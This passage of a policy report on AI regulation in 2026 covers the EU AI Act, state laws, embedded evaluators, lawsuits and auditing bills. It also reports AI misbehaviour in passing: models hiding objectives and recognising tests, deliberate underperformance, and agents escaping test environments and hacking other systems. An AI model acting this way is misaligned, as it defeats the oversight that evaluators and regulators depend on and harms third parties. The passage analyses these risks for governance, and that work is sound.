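Binding standards can fail too. The European Union has postponed its most detailed rules on AI, and Colorado replaced its AI law before any company had to obey it. Even a rule in force may require evidence that no inspector can get, or depend on an agency that never uses its powers.

### Defining "an appropriate level of accuracy"

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams. Once the rules apply, developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Article 15 also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", but does not specify the level or how to measure it.

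Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from suitable people. A program that rejects everyone is useless, but it is 90% accurate because it is right about the 900 unsuitable applicants. A better program selects 80 of the suitable applicants and 70 of the unsuitable ones. It makes 90 mistakes, so it is 91% accurate. Both programs would meet a rule requiring 90% accuracy, but only the better one would meet a rule requiring a program to find three-quarters of the suitable applicants.

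The act leaves such details to technical standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the act. A company may show compliance another way, but without a standard it has to guess what a regulator will accept.

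CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even the finished standards may not set specific error rates. One general document can hardly set the same rate for exam marking and border checks, so it is more likely to give developers a method for choosing a measure and justifying a level. Developers must state that level in the instructions for use, so inspectors can test the figure, although the developers will have chosen it themselves.

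The rule on human oversight has a similar gap. It requires developers to help the people overseeing a system to "correctly interpret" its output. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that the act does not specify how faithful an explanation must be or how to check it. A developer could arguably comply by providing a saliency map, even though some saliency maps barely change when researchers randomize the model's weights.

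Because the standards were late, companies had a good argument for the postponement agreed in May 2026, which moved the start of the duties for hiring and similar uses to December 2027. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so another late standard will not automatically cause another delay. But job applicants will still wait 16 more months for protections legislators approved in 2024.

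Most developers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, will also assess their own products before selling them. National regulators can inspect a system later and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act set a general duty instead of relying on technical standards. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies complained that the law was vague and expensive to follow, and the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care but requires notices, reasons for unfavourable decisions, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review.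 Hartzog and colleagues call procedural rules of this kind half measures.

Narrow prohibitions have been easier to write. The AI Act's bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work and some forms of social scoring have applied since February 2025. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

California now forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An inspector can ask whether a person made the decision without needing an accuracy standard. The state's chamber of commerce objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, because a manager could approve every dismissal the software recommends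 without reading the file.

### Proving that a model has no hidden aim

An inspector can measure how many honest claimants a welfare model flags, but showing that a frontier model is not concealing an objective is much harder. Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want this assurance and that the usual tests cannot provide it. Behavioural tests record only what a model writes or does, so a model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as one without a hidden objective.

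Suppose 500 of every 10,000 models have a hidden objective, and all 500 recognise when they are being tested and behave well. All 10,000 pass, so the chance that a model that passed has a hidden objective is still 5%. Suppose an inspector also examines the models' activations with a probe that catches 95% of the models with a hidden objective and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Of the models that pass both checks, 25 have a hidden objective and 9,405 do not, so the risk falls to about 0.3%.

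Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes did about this well at spotting deceptive responses. But researchers devised the scenarios, and a real hidden objective might look different inside the model. The researchers also had access to the model's activations, which outside inspectors usually lack.

Seth and Sankarapu call this problem the audit gap. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they estimate the level of access that its safety claims assume and compare it with what outside evaluators normally get. Access ranges from sending prompts to reading documents to full access to a model's internals. They rate California's SB 53 among the worst cases because it addresses catastrophic risk, which seems to require evidence from inside the model, while outsiders mostly see outputs and documents.

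These ratings depend on how one reads the law, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the original wording. A company could comply fully with SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objective, and the danger is that the public or a legislator takes compliance as proof anyway.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are good enough for many claims, including limits on bias and findings that a model has a particular ability. For the harder claims, they propose adding evidence from inside the model to the voluntary testing that already takes place before release. In a pilot, a developer claiming that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons would supply three results:

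- A probe of the model's activations that recognises such requests.
- An experiment showing that refusals drop when researchers disable particular parts of the model.
- A comparison showing that the relevant patterns appeared during safety training.

An outside evaluator would repeat the work in a secure computing environment and publish the result, including any failure. The evaluator or another independent body would set minimum scores in advance, so the developer could not choose an easy pass mark. Parts of this process are feasible now for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full process is not yet practical for the largest models.

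Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection is that the proposal might replace one weak form of assurance with another. A probe can give repeatable results without detecting what people think it detects, and a developer could train a model to pass. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes cheating harder but not impossible. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should ask developers to prove less.

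A better reply comes from researchers in AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims. A law could require developers to isolate experimental agents from the internet, monitor them, and stop them when an alarm sounds. An inspector could check those precautions by trying to get out of the test environment, without knowing any model's aims. Such a rule would have applied directly to the Hugging Face attack. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control and internal evidence address different questions, since control protects people only while the precautions hold. That is true, but legislators can write a rule about precautions now, before interpretability matures.

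A binding limit adds an obligation to act on the findings of the other three responses, so it still depends on them. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can give serious help with a biological weapon. An inspector would need the developer to disclose which versions exist and what safeguards each one has. She would then have to test what the model can do, and she might need interpretability tools to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming. The welfare agency's 2% cap would similarly depend on complete records of honest claims, and officials would have to compare groups to see whether the remaining errors fell mainly on one.

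### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR show that an outside evaluator can learn much more than the public may see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a chain of claims about the company's models, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without Anthropic knowing. The report also lists reasons for doubt, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

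METR reviewed these claims in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve.

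The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that METR staff later received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

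METR had much more access for two documents published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and METR cannot make the company act when they disagree about whether a model has crossed one.

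The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe the important evidence that was missing. Readers have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said was open to several interpretations.

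### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company monitors all its internal uses of the model, or how staff respond to an alarm.

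In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

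OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The detailed terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

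| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator does | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risk with employee-like access | Can require some redactions but cannot veto findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models undermine efforts to align or control them | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
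| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions |

METR's first project at OpenAI examines misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

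The terms limit what the public can learn. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so Transluce could find a similar danger and be unable to tell the public. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can raise them inside OpenAI.

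In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers say the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, who she said "tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more staff. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

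Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to state publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access requests that OpenAI refused, and it is taking no payment for the project. These terms make a suspicious redaction easier to notice than it would be in an ordinary system card. The companies agreed to all this voluntarily, though, and an evaluator who finds something alarming can report it but cannot stop a training run.

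### The European Commission's new powers

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with €30 billion in turnover is therefore €900 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

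The duties are less precise than the fines. Makers of models that pose what the act calls systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice, but the code lets it define its own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. The Commission can challenge those choices, which California's attorney general cannot easily do under SB 53.

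The act's first major test may come soon. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web had reported that some lawyers argued a research exemption covers such tests. The act does exclude research and testing before a model goes on the market. If that exclusion covers an attack on another company's servers, the Commission could have no power over a dangerous experiment, even though it could fine a company for poor paperwork on a released model.

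### Older laws applied to AI

Courts and regulators have also applied laws that do not mention AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that used its hiring software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Workday argued that discrimination law covered the employers, not their software supplier. In 2024, the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly let it do part of the work of rejecting candidates. The judge later let older applicants across the country seek to join the age claim, and the June 2026 ruling also allowed class claims over race and sex. New York City's hiring law places duties only on employers, not on suppliers such as Workday.

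Unlike a published audit, the lawsuit lets Mobley's lawyers ask the court to make Workday hand over evidence, and Workday could have to pay damages. No agency had to agree to bring the case, which matters now that the federal government has largely stopped pursuing unintentional discrimination. But after almost four years, no court has decided whether the software was biased.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took successful action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, but only after the harm was over. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The agency's complaint described thousands of false matches, many from blurry images. Staff followed customers, searched them or accused them of crimes in front of their families. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches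 were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices. To use that power, it must show that a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It also alleged that Rite Aid had broken an earlier order on data security. The settlement, announced in December 2023, banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for security. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to test and monitor any similar biometric system it used later.

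The order set a fully enforceable standard, but only for one company. Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the order, and it closed its last shops in 2025. The order served as a warning to other retailers about what the FTC considered unfair, but it did not set an error rate they had to meet. A clearer rule could have specified in advance how well the system had to work and required Rite Aid to test it before staff approached any customers.

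### Auditors in Washington and Sacramento

The White House is trying to bring in auditors without a new law. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before there are agreed standards to audit against.

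The accord could add outside checks to what companies publish about themselves, and a public deadline makes it easy to see when an auditor is missing. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no set penalty.

According to WilmerHale, two California acts signed in 2026 create a state-recognised framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, as Connecticut and Virginia have done. Another California act requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and allows children who suffer actual harm to sue. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that dozens of countries also want compulsory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

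The most ambitious auditing proposal is Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Evaluators: the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, so companies would no longer choose their own.
- Risk assessments: developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before release.
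- Incidents: the reporting rules would cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- Emergency orders: the state's Office of Emergency Services could act to contain an incident. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it could suspend a model's training, use or release.

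The bill would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that its computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure. Its strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, whereas SB 53's extra duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A laboratory that spends that much on research but has nothing to sell would therefore be subject to the bill's strictest duties, though it can avoid SB 53's extra duties however powerful its models are.

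Faster reporting would not have alerted OpenAI to its own agents' attack, but state-assigned evaluators might have noticed that the company's monitoring system was not running during the tests. They would still face the problem that Seth and Sankarapu describe, because access to a company does not provide a reliable test for hidden objectives. The emergency power matters because it would let officials stop a dangerous experiment without first proving what the model's objective was.

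A companion bill, SB 27, would go further. Newsweek reports that developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing power among risk reduction, research and serving customers. The state could limit the share that goes to frontier research and delay the internal use of models that automate that research. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, so such a limit would be easier to check, but a company might still make a dangerous advance with fewer chips.

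California's attorney general supports both bills, but neither is law. Congress could block them. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the override would last for three years after the act passed. Its sponsors had not introduced it by early December.
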